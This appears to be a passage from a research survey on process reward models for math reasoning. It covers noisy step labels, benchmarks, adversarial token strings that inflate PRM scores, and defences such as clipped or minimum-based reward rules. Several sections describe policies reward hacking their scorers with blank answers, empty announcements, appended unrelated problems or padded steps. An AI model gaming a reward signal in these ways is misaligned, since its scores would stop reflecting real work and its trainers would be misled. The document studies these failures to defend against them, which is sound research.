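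Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied the visual dataset mentioned above, which has 565,096 solutions. The dataset marks a step correct if at least one of 16 rollouts succeeds, and by this rule only 3.6% of steps count as wrong. The researchers focused on steps marked correct after only one or two successes. They treat each step's true success rate as unknown, update their estimate of it using the number of successes observed, and show that a step marked correct is more likely to be unreliable the fewer successes it had.

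Requiring more successes before labelling a step correct lowered PRM scores on a human-labelled benchmark of visual reasoning. A PRM trained under the usual rule scored 65.1, compared with 64.3 when the rule required at least two successes and 63.0 when it required three. Training on soft labels gave 61.5. Li and colleagues' explanation, which matches the worked example, is that steps with few successes include valid steps in hard problems as well as wrong steps that a rollout happened to repair, so a stricter rule removes some labelling errors but adds others.

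They had more success choosing which solutions to train on. If p is the share of a solution's steps marked correct and R is the average success rate of those steps, their score is

(p × (1 − p) + 0.05) × R

which favours solutions that mix right and wrong steps and whose correct steps are reliable. Training on the top 10% of solutions by this score gave 65.5, slightly better than the full dataset, and a random 10% gave 62.9. With a second base model, the method needed 25% of the data to match the full set. Choosing by reliability alone did worse than choosing at random, presumably because those solutions contain few errors to learn from.

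The result implies that noise limits these PRMs more than a shortage of data does. Li and colleagues give a reason, using a simplified model in which a fraction η of labels flips at random. One part of a training update's expected squared size depends on how informative the step is. The flips multiply that part by 1 − 4η, so it vanishes when a quarter of the labels are wrong. Real labelling errors are not random flips, but the rates measured on PRM800K are well above a quarter.

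### Labels from a model judge

A judge model reads the solution and marks each step. It needs no known answer or rollouts, but it has to be a strong model. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 19.9, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 61.2, GPT-4o 61.9 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, 71.5. These models all date from 2024, so current judges could probably score higher.

Agreement with a judge's labels can vary widely with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that answer questions by searching documents, using QwQ-32B as the judge that labels steps. The research team labelled 50 solutions by the same criteria and agreed with the judge on 84% of steps. A second audit used a frontier model and measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12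 for intermediate reasoning.

The paper attributes the last figure to the subjective criterion, which was whether a thought added useful new information, and notes that reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit. In mathematics, nearly all the steps would be reasoning steps. Looking for errors is easier than judging usefulness, so the result should not carry over in full to a judge that looks for errors, but it supports DeepSeek's doubt about free-form reasoning.

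*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, combines a judge with rollouts and keeps only the solutions on which the two agree. This works to the extent that they make different mistakes. If rollout labels are wrong on 30% of steps, the judge is wrong on 15%, and the mistakes are independent, the two agree on 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64% of steps. Only 7% of the agreed labels are wrong, but the other 36% of steps are discarded. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a solution is often hard to finish from a step that is hard to judge, and the remaining errors will be concentrated in the hard steps.

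Ding and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained on the different kinds of label, all built on Qwen2.5-Math. The last column gives accuracy when the PRM chooses the best of eight answers, averaged over four maths benchmarks. A majority vote scored 68.7%.

| Labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts alone | 445,000 | 28.9 | 68.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 69.3% |
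| Rollouts, cleaned by self-confidence | 197,000 | 59.1 | 70.1% |
| Rollouts filtered by a judge (Qwen) | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | 70.1% |

The Qwen team's PRM is far ahead on error detection and beats even the 72-billion-parameter judge. It was still the strongest in the comparison that Gan and colleagues published in 2026. ProcessBench measures agreement with human annotators, so a score of 100 would mean full agreement, and the best PRMs in these comparisons score about 74. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, Qwen's PRM passes 83.0% of the sound solutions and finds the first error in 55.2% of the faulty ones.

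When reasoning can be translated into formal logic, a program can judge the steps. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) rewrites each step of a logic problem as a separate inference and checks it with Z3, an automated solver. For grade-school maths, it uses a 7-billion-parameter model to translate the problems into the language of Isabelle, a proof checker. The checker's verdict on the formal statement is reliable, so the remaining risk is that the translation misrepresents the original. The approach is also limited to problems that a model can translate.

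### What a benchmark score leaves out

ProcessBench scores in the table range from 28.9 to 73.5, while best-of-eight accuracy varies by less than two points. Detecting the first error precisely is evidently not very important for picking a good answer.

A PRM's F1 on ProcessBench may not be the right guide for training. The models that wrote the benchmark's solutions were not being optimized against a PRM, so the solutions contain ordinary mistakes, whereas a policy in training can end up writing blank pages, single sentences or copied questions. No solution in the benchmark looks like that, so a PRM could give a blank page any score without lowering its F1. Experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues show that PRMs do differ in how they score such outputs, and that the PRM closer to human labels can be the worse one to train on.

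### Labels without supervision

Gadetsky and colleagues train their PRM, uPRM, on solutions without step labels or known answers. The method relies on a language model's existing, though imperfect, ability to tell which steps are right. They write a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, then take the probability that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigns to each sign. The score for a first error at step j has the same form as the training objective in the previous section, with these probabilities in place of the PRM's.

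The score is more reliable when the model assesses about 13 solutions together, because the earlier ones serve as examples. But the model also picks up the pattern of the earlier signs, so it gives a high score to any labelling that treats all the solutions alike, such as one that marks them all as faulty from the first step. To counter this, the researchers subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of a batch has such extreme labels. They then train the PRM, a fine-tuned copy of the same model, to place first errors where the joint score is high. This took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for ordinary supervised training on the same solutions.

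The resulting labels agree poorly with human labels. On PRM800K, whose solutions it trained on, uPRM found the human-marked first error in 33% of the faulty solutions and accepted 65% of the error-free ones. On ProcessBench's four sets it scored between 39.8 and 58.3, which was 8 to 13 points above the same model judging solutions one at a time but well below Qwen's PRM.

### Training policies on uPRM

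For comparison, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a second PRM with the same architecture on the same solutions, but with PRM800K's human labels. They then used both PRMs as rewards in training three policies on the harder MATH problems. Each run lasted up to 532 updates, with 8 solutions to each of 64 problems per update, and was repeated with three random seeds. The reward for a solution was approximately its lowest step score. A baseline used only an answer check. The table gives accuracy averaged over three maths benchmarks. An asterisk marks results from the last checkpoint saved before reward hacking set in.

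| Policy | Answer check | PRM with human labels | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | collapsed too early to test | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | collapsed too early to test | 48.6%* |

Every policy trained with the human-label PRM ended up reward hacking. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 updates, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed after several hundred. The collapsed policies wrote nothing, or little more than two line breaks, and the PRM gave these outputs a reward of about 0.65. Adding an answer check on 10% of the data did not prevent the collapse, and the smallest policy collapsed earlier with it.

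The two maths-tuned policies trained on uPRM showed no sign of hacking throughout the run. Qwen2.5-7B hacked uPRM after about 100 updates, but in a milder way, by writing one correct opening step and stopping. When asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it explained only that there were two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and received a reward of 0.99.

For the maths-tuned policies, this comes close to the standard set in the first section, since they did not collapse and ended up ahead of policies trained with an answer check. But the margins are modest, and the researchers used the same training settings throughout, taken from earlier work on step rewards, which may not suit the answer check. The runs were also only about a twentieth as long as R1-Zero's, and a policy that has not learned to exploit a PRM's weak points in 532 updates may still do so later.

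The two PRMs differ in both their labels and their training method, because uPRM is trained with reinforcement learning and the other with ordinary supervised learning. To separate the two effects, Gadetsky and colleagues had uPRM label the steps of PRM800K, then trained a third PRM on those labels with supervised learning. Qwen2.5-7B trained against this third PRM no longer gave blank answers, but it hacked the reward in another way, by packing a whole solution into a single step. The researchers conclude that the labelling pattern affects which hacks appear more than the training method does.

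The evidence for this is limited because it comes from one policy. The new hack also differed slightly from the one uPRM had produced, so the training method probably has some influence too. The new hack may be less harmful. In the published example, the single step contains a complete and correct solution, so the PRM now in effect scores whole answers.

Gadetsky and colleagues leave the precise source of uPRM's robustness to future work, and they do not explain why a PRM trained on careful human labels would reward blank output. One possible reason is the convention of stopping at the first error. A faulty solution then contributes at most one step labeled wrong and often several labeled correct, so a PRM with nothing to assess may default to the more common label. The human annotators were marking real attempts at problems, so the training data probably included few blank outputs labeled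 wrong.

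## How policies exploit what a step scorer misses

The blank pages that earned a reward of 0.65 in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments illustrate DeepSeek's third objection, that training on a model-based PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking. The rule that combines step scores can add other loopholes, such as a sum that grows with every extra step. In 2025 and 2026, several teams deliberately looked for texts that PRMs overrate. They edited solutions, searched for strings that raise a PRM's score, and trained policies on PRM scores alone to see what the policies would produce.

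### Edits that should and should not matter

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for a robust PRM. Its score should stay the same when someone rewords a solution without changing the reasoning, and fall sharply when someone breaks the logic. Adding an optimised string of tokens to a flawed solution should not raise the score. Finally, a policy trained to maximise the score should become more accurate as the score rises.

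The team tested open PRMs from two families. Skywork's PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of eventual success, so the team rated each solution by its last step's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so the team used the lowest step score.

For the first two requirements, they built PRM-BiasBench, which takes solutions from ProcessBench and has GPT-4o alter them in eight ways. Four edits leave the reasoning unchanged. The other four should lower the score. They swap in an unrelated question, change the numbers in the question but not in the solution, insert a false assumption, or delete the question. GPT-4o then checked that each edit had worked as intended, and the researchers inspected the cases where the score moved by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

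| Edit | Qwen PRM (7B) | Skywork PRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making the text longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Making the text shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs easily meet the first requirement but are uneven on the second. Qwen's PRM lowers its score sharply for changed numbers and false assumptions, though many solutions with a false assumption still kept nearly their full score. Skywork's PRM lowers its score for all four damaging edits, but rarely by much.

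Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning. The table supports only part of this. Changing the numbers in a question doesn't affect the solution's fluency, yet it lowered Qwen's average score by 0.85, so the Qwen PRM must be comparing the solution with the question. Deleting the question is also a doubtful test, because a solution often restates enough of the problem for a reader to follow it.

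The paper's results for unrelated questions are inconsistent. According to the main text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalises the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, while Qwen's largely fails to detect it. But in the summary statistics, Skywork's average drop is only 0.20, which is too small if it reliably drops by about 0.8, and Qwen's average drop is larger. It is therefore unclear which PRM misses mismatched questions. This weakens the paper's suggestion that PRMs with complementary weaknesses could compensate for each other.

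### Optimised strings

To test the third requirement, the researchers used the PRM's gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise its score on eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems. They then added the same strings to eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems.

Adding a 100-token string raised the average score of the smallest PRM, Skywork-1.5B, on the new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The strings were mostly connecting words and formatting, the kind found in any worked solution. Skywork-7B's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.39 at best. Qwen's PRM scored the new solutions lower with the 100-token string than without it, 0.25 against 0.29.

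The paper attributes Qwen's resistance to the use of the lowest step score, since raising one step's score does not help if another's falls. But on the eight solutions used in the search, Qwen's score fell from 0.66 to 0.44, even though the search was meant to raise it. The search probably failed to find an attack, which is weaker evidence than showing that none exists. Eight solutions is also a very small sample.

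Such an attack needs access to the PRM's weights, but a policy in training receives only scores for the solutions it writes. The attack is therefore weak evidence of which flaws the policy will find. The PRM that best resisted the attack failed fastest when a policy trained on it.

### Training on the scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using the score from a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the same problems peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped attempting the problems and answered each one with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

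The team then asked how much of the Skywork reward came from style. They took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, had them reworded with the mathematics unchanged, and scored them again. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, the trained policy 0.641, and the trained policy's reworded solutions 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared with the wording is

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

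The paper calls the other 57% the content component, but it isn't evidence of real improvement. The policy hardly ever solved a problem, so most of the content that earned the extra reward was presumably wrong too.

Rewording moved Skywork's average score by 0.17 here, compared with 0.02 in PRM-BiasBench. The two tests used PRMs of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap. But a PRM whose scores barely depend on wording in ordinary solutions may still respond to the particular wording that a policy has learned from it, and a benchmark of ordinary solutions cannot reveal this in advance.

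The collapse under Qwen's PRM has a different cause. The announcement is empty but contains no error, so even a more accurate validity model would score it highly. Preventing the collapse requires a different remedy, such as a rule that a solution without a final answer gets no reward.

These runs are a harsh and in some ways unfair test. The policy was small and the problems were far too hard for it, so most groups of solutions would have contained no right answer, and GRPO with an answer check would have taught it little either. The researchers report no such run for comparison. Because the policy had hardly any correct solutions to reinforce, its reward could rise only through the PRM's mistakes or omissions. A policy that already solved a third of its problems could also have raised its reward by solving more of them.

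The reward also had no verifiable part. That is a sensible way to isolate the PRM, but few people would train a policy that way if they had the answers. Adding an answer check does not guarantee safety, however, as Gadetsky and colleagues found. Tiwari and colleagues still show that ordinary training, with no intent to attack, can produce outputs that these two PRMs score far too highly within a hundred updates.

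### A scorer trained without known answers

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable case in *ScalePRM*. They trained a PRM without any known answers and used it to train a stronger policy on problems that it could often solve. Their PRM is generative, meaning it writes out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict.

A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A 32-billion-parameter model then checked every solution 16 times without seeing the known answer, and a majority vote of those checks decided each step's label. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, against 76% for a single check. A PRM trained on the checks that matched the vote scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.2 for a PRM whose checker had seen the known answer. The researchers attribute the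 gap to a checker's tendency, once it has seen the answer, to accept flawed steps when the result is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems. In the main version, the PRM checked the steps and then scored the whole solution 1 or 0, and that score was the reward.

In the first attempt, policies learned within 50 to 100 updates to add an unrelated problem to their response and solve it, and their test accuracy dropped to near zero. In a published example, the problem asks how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The right answer is 204, but the policy answered 2.5, then wrote out an exercise multiplying a small matrix by −1/2 and solved that correctly. The PRM gave the response a reward of 1.0, apparently because it was judging the second problem. Training with a version of the reward model that gave only a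 verdict, with no step checks, lasted until about update 400 and then collapsed as well.

Rahman and colleagues stopped the trick with rules a program can enforce. A solution must contain exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer, and any solution that breaks a rule earns zero. The table shows accuracy averaged over six maths benchmarks with these rules in place.

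| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the policy before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Match with the known answer | 43.9% |
| PRM that gives step verdicts without reasons | 44.1% |
| PRM that reasons about each step first | 47.4% |

The reasoning PRM beat the answer check on all six benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks are small, and its lead on each AIME exam is one problem out of 30. But it also leads when accuracy is averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem, with a mean across the six benchmarks of about 45.2%, compared with about 41.4% for the answer check. A control run with random rewards produced no improvement.

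It is surprising that a PRM without access to the answers could train a policy better than answer checking does. One plausible reason is that the PRM can withhold reward from a bad argument that happens to reach the right number. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the PRM has twice as many parameters as the policy and has to write an evaluation of all 16 solutions to every problem, while the answer-checking baseline got no extra samples to make up for that computation.

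The repair left the PRM unchanged. It was still just as easy to distract, but the policy could no longer distract it in that particular way. The researchers wrote the rules after seeing the failure, and in a longer run someone would have to notice the next trick and write a rule for it.

Policies could also exploit some of the other rewards by changing the number of steps. In one, 60% of the reward came from the verdict and 40% from the share of steps marked correct. A solution with 8 correct steps out of 10 can raise that share from 80% to 90% by adding ten trivial steps, and the policy's solutions grew longer throughout training. One problem, about finding the number bases in which 17 divides 97, took 19 steps at update 80 and 39 steps at update 270, with the same correct answer. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four ways of using the PRM. Another design divided each step's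 reward by the number of steps, and the policy packed its entire solution into one step.

The team also tried rewarding a solution for matching the most common answer in its group, with no PRM involved. This worked for about 150 updates, after which the policy gave the same wrong answer every time, because identical answers always earn the full reward. Majority voting had produced reliable labels from a fixed model, but it failed as a reward for a model that was still training.

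### What a catalogue of failures can certify

If tricks keep appearing one at a time, a developer might prefer to search for them all before training. Shihab and Afrin (2026) built such a search in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* and worked out what its results can guarantee.

They count an edit as an exploit only if it makes a correct solution incorrect while raising the PRM's score, and they define the gain as the size of that rise. Their search method, MAP-Elites, keeps the worst exploit found in each of 25 cells, one for each combination of five types of edit and five strengths. The types include repeating a wrong answer and surrounding it with confident mathematical language. This method finds a range of different failures, whereas a search for the single worst exploit tends to return many versions of the same one.

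The search found 44 exploits of Qwen's PRM on correct solutions to 107 GSM8K problems when each solution's score was the average of its step scores. These fell in 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest gain was 0.294. Nearly all the damage came from one type of edit, which follows a wrong answer with fluent sentences claiming to check it. About 17% of the problems had at least one exploit, but only 4% had one with a gain above 0.1. The search found only one exploit when the solution's score was its lowest step score instead. The same search on a PRM from the RLHFlow project found hundreds of exploits, but none had a gain above 0.005.

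Suppose a developer retrains the PRM on the catalogue and shows that a share ρ of the cells are now safe, meaning that no edit in them gains more than a small amount ε. Let U be the worst gain that was possible in the remaining cells before the repair, and ζ the most that the repair has made any of them worse. Then

average of the cells' worst gains ≤ ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × (U + ζ)

and at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells can have a gain above ε. With ρ = 0.9, ε = 0.02, U = 1 and ζ = 0, the average is at most about 0.12.

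The coverage figure does not limit the worst remaining exploit. If every cell starts with a gain of 1 and the developer repairs all but one, the worst remaining gain is still 1. Shihab and Afrin also simulated a less extreme landscape of 576 cells. After repairs to 96% of the cells, the worst remaining gain was 62% of the original maximum, and with one cell left unrepaired it was 15%.

This limit matters more for training than for ranking, because a policy in training may end up in a single unrepaired cell if it can get there.

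A guarantee about the worst case needs more information. If similar edits have similar gains, so that the gain changes by at most L per unit of distance between two edits, and if every possible edit lies within a distance r of one that the developer has tested, then

worst gain ≤ ε + L × r

With estimates from Qwen's catalogue (L = 0.46, r = 1 and ε = 0.02), this formula gives 0.48. That is higher than the worst exploit the researchers found, so it rules out nothing. The figure fell to 0.02 only when the tested set included every cell, and even then it applied only to those 25 cells, not to everything a policy could write. The researchers say these numbers are illustrations and certify nothing. Nobody has a usable measure of distance between arbitrary solutions, and failing to find an exploit in a cell does not prove that the cell has none.

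### Adversarial training

Shihab and Afrin tried to repair Qwen's PRM by fine-tuning it to score each edited solution lower than its original, with a second loss term that kept its scores on ordinary solutions steady. They then ran a new search on 54 problems not used in the repair. Of these, 8 had an exploit before the repair and 2 to 4 did afterwards, depending on the random seed. The largest gain fell less, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so it could still be almost two thirds of its original size.

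The PRM also became better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, though its scores were less accurate as probabilities. Training on randomly chosen attacks worked as well as training on the catalogue, while training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing. The improvement therefore came from adversarial training itself, and developers can use the catalogue to see which kinds of failure exist. Every exploit in the repair data was of the fake-checking type, so the experiment did not test whether the repair would protect against other types. It also did not include training a policy on the repaired PRM.

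*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator policy and a PRM continuously against each other. The generator alters a correct step from a reference solution to introduce an error that the PRM will miss, and the PRM classifies steps as correct or incorrect. The PRM earns +1 for a right classification and −1 for a wrong one. The generator earns +1 if its step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM detects the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The −1 discourages the generator from copying the original step.

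The generator and the PRM were both 8-billion-parameter models. Half of the PRM's training examples were reference steps, and half came from current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM would still detect earlier kinds of errors. In one problem about rolling a die, the generator at first miscounted the faces and later made subtler errors, such as taking a plain average where the problem called for a weighted one.

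The paper proves that the game has an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and that a suitable training method converges to it. The convergence proof relies on a property that holds for the players' probabilities over outputs but not for the weights of a neural network. The researchers say in a footnote that they do not claim to find the equilibrium in practice.

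They then trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B with GRPO on MATH problems under three different rewards. JEEBench contains questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Reward | MATH | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Final answer only | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| PRM trained on labels from a tree search | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
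| Adversarially trained PRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

If these results hold up, the adversarially trained PRM meets the condition that training with a PRM should beat the same training without one, and it does so by a wide margin. But the main results are final accuracies, which do not show whether reward and accuracy rose together throughout the run. The paper also reports that the untrained policy scored 53.0% on AIME and 23.3% on AMC, although AMC is the easier exam that students take to qualify for AIME. This suggests that two columns were swapped, which makes an independent replication more desirable.

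The game also doesn't match the failures that other teams have seen. The generator corrupts one step in an otherwise normal solution, so the PRM becomes good at detecting subtle errors. The policies that hacked their PRMs did so with blank pages, a single opening sentence and a second problem added at the end. The game doesn't reward the generator for writing such things, so the PRM isn't trained to reject them. A better adversary might be the policy itself, with people or a program labelling its highest-scoring outputs as training continues. This would mean retraining the PRM alongside the policy, which DeepSeek had found too expensive.

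Another weak point is the game's test of whether the generator's step is really wrong. A program compares the step with the reference solution on wording, names and numbers, and the order of operations. A valid step that takes an unusual route could fail this comparison, and the PRM would then learn to reject it.

The errors that the trained PRM still missed were more mathematical. It accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions, such as applying a convergence test for alternating series to a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to produce mistakes like these. In a separate test, enlarging the generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters helped more than enlarging the PRM by the same amount.

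### Larger scorers and combinations of scorers

The token attacks suggest that size helps, since Skywork's PRM was far harder to fool at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. Size also helped in an older study of reward models for whole answers, by Gao and colleagues, on which DeepSeek relies. According to Tiwari and colleagues' summary of that study, larger reward models delayed the decline in true performance but did not prevent it. A delay may be enough for a developer if training ends before the decline.

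Making a process reward model (PRM) larger cannot help if it rewards the wrong thing. Policies learned to get the maximum reward from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM by writing empty sentences, which fully met its scoring criteria. This happened faster than policies hacked the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM.

Combining PRMs could help if they have different blind spots, because a text would have to fool all of them at once. Some evidence suggests they do. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) applied three harmless edits to 4,687 solutions and measured how much each edit weakened the correlation between a PRM's scores and the correctness of the answers. Reordering independent steps weakened it most for Math-Shepherd and Skywork's PRM, while adding redundant steps weakened it most for PRMs from Qwen and DeepSeek. Confident phrases such as "clearly" had little effect on any of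 them.

It is less clear whether exploits carry over from one PRM to another. Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy whose solutions scored well under the PRM used in training but not under Math-Shepherd, which suggests that exploits often do not carry over and that a second PRM would have exposed this one. In Shihab and Afrin's tests, however, every edit that exploited Qwen's PRM also raised the score from RLHFlow's, and 93% of the edits that exploited RLHFlow's PRM worked on Qwen's. But RLHFlow's gains were so small that this may reflect little more than a slight shared preference for longer text.

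The one direct test of a combination, in *EST-PRM*, had modest results. Shihab and colleagues paired Math-Shepherd with a general language model acting as a critic and took the lower of the two scores. The pair was the most balanced of three simple defences at detecting altered solutions, with an AUROC of 0.72. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random altered solution above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The edits were fixed in advance, and an adversary that adapts to the combination would presumably evade detection more often.

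A pair of scorers could be more useful when they measure different things. Taking the lower of a validity score and a value score would probably have stopped the collapse onto one empty sentence, since that sentence contains no error but makes no progress on a hard problem. None of these studies trained a policy on such a pair, and it would roughly double the compute needed for scoring.

### "Inevitable", or usual so far

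No test can yet show that a PRM has no exploitable errors left, so DeepSeek's claim is persuasive if training is unlimited. But a real run is finite. The policy explores only text it has some chance of writing, often with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started, and errors it never reaches do no harm.

The experiments support calling hacking "usual so far", since most policies trained on a fixed PRM with nothing to restrain them ended up hacking it, sometimes within 100 updates. The exceptions are the two maths-tuned policies trained on uPRM, the ScalePRM policy after the format rules, and possibly the policy that Juneja and colleagues trained. All of them outperformed a policy trained on final answers, which is hard to reconcile with "inevitably" unless the word refers only to much longer training. The uPRM runs were far shorter than R1-Zero's, and nobody has yet tested a repaired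 PRM in training as long as DeepSeek had in mind.

How long a repair lasts may also depend on the kind of hack. A simple program can detect empty answers, missing results and appended problems, but it would miss a fluent proof that applies a theorem where it does not hold, unless the answer is also wrong. Weak policies have mostly found the crude tricks, perhaps because those were the easiest way to raise the reward. A stronger policy that can no longer use them might learn to write convincing but invalid proofs, and the defences tested so far are weakest against those.

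## How step scores are combined, and which rules can be gamed

A PRM scores each step, but a training algorithm needs a single quantity to increase. An aggregation rule, such as a sum, minimum or product, combines the step scores into the solution's return, which is the total reward it collects. Several hacks in the previous section, such as adding trivial steps to raise the share marked correct, exploited this rule and would have worked even if the PRM had judged every step accurately. This part of DeepSeek's third objection is the easiest to address, since changing the rule takes a few lines of code and no new labels.

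### Two solutions under six rules

Suppose a policy writes two solutions to the same problem. Solution A is right, and its four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Solution B is wrong. Its twelve steps restate the question, define symbols and name a theorem that might help, but never reach an answer. Each step in B gets 0.95, which is fair for a PRM that scores validity, because none of the steps contains an error.

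The table lists six ways to combine the scores. The geometric mean takes the nth root of the product of n scores to remove the effect of length.

| Rule | A (right) | B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Only the product ranks A first, and only because B is long. With ten steps instead of twelve, B would score 0.60 and rank first. The sum ranks B first mostly because B has more steps. The mean, minimum, last step and geometric mean rank B first because B's lowest step score is higher than A's highest. Switching among these four rules cannot help, so training needs other information about which solution solved the problem.

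An outcome reward usually supplies it. If A earns 1 for its right answer and B earns 0, A wins under every rule except the sum, where B still leads 11.4 to 4.5. A sum of positive scores can grow without limit, so it can outweigh a reward of 1 for being right, while a rule whose result always lies between 0 and 1 cannot.

### What an empty step earns

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that summing step scores can fail badly even alongside an outcome reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on maths problems. The policy received a reward of 5 for a right answer, plus the PRM's score for every step it wrote. The PRM was trained on hard Monte Carlo labels from eight rollouts per step.

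The policy solved 24.9% of the MATH test set before training and 11.2% after one pass through the training problems. A policy trained on the outcome reward alone solved 30.6%. One of the hacked solutions, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the PRM scored at 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji, and the solution's return was 146.

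The PRM correctly gave those late steps low scores, such as 0.12 for "ready" and 0.13 for "nothing". But when step scores are summed, any score above zero raises the total, so 42 steps at 0.12 add as much reward as a right answer.

Ordinary corrections for length did not solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues tried the normalised sum that DeepSeek had used in 2024, accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five. They also took a model's solution to a word problem about baseball cards and padded it by adding lines such as "Step done", repeating a middle step, or repeating the final sentence. All three kinds of padding still raised the return when each step carried a penalty. Dividing the scores by the number of steps also failed when the final sentence was repeated enough times.

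Their own remedies, Clip and Delta, change what an extra step can earn. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

r_k = min(score_k − η, 0)

With η = 0.85, A's step rewards are 0, −0.05, 0 and 0, and all of B's are 0. Harmless padding now adds nothing to the total, and a nonsense step scored 0.12 lowers it by 0.73. The PRM still scores B slightly higher, but adding the outcome reward brings the totals to 0.95 for A and 0 for B.

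Delta rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next one's. For a solution with K steps,

r_k = score_k − score_(k+1), for k < K − 1

r_(K−1) = score_(K−1)

r_K = 0

The last step gets no PRM reward because the outcome reward already covers that step. A's step rewards are 0.1, −0.1, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of its first step. B's step rewards cancel in the same way, so they add up to 0.95 however many steps it has. With the outcome reward included, A's total is 1.9 and B's is 0.95.

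PPO credits each step with the rewards from that point onward. For every step but the last, this credit under Delta is the step's own score plus the outcome reward, so later padding adds nothing to the credit of earlier steps. But Delta can still reward safe steps over useful ones. Replacing a necessary step that scores 0.8 with a bland one that scores 0.95 gains 0.15. If a right answer earns a reward of 5, the replacement raises the step's expected credit unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by 3 percentage points or more.

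In training, both remedies prevented the collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 30.3% on MATH with Clip alone, 30.7% with Delta alone, and 31.4% with Clip followed by Delta, against 30.6% with the outcome reward alone. Gao and colleagues also compared the combination with the outcome reward on six policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. When the policies always chose the most likely next token, the combination scored about 0.4 points higher on MATH on average, though one of the six policies did worse. When the policies sampled their answers at random, it scored 1.2 points higher on average, and all six did better. The remedies made the PRM safe to use, but it added little to an outcome reward that checks every answer.

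### Training on the worst step

A different way to limit the return is to use only the lowest score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noted that people who use PRMs to pick among finished answers often rank each answer by its lowest step score, but then switch to a sum for training. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum for both. If step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t is

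credit_t = score_w, for t ≤ w

credit_t = 0, for t > w

Steps before the worst one get its score too, because they led to it, and steps after it get 0 from the PRM. In solution A, the first two steps get 0.8 and the last two get 0.

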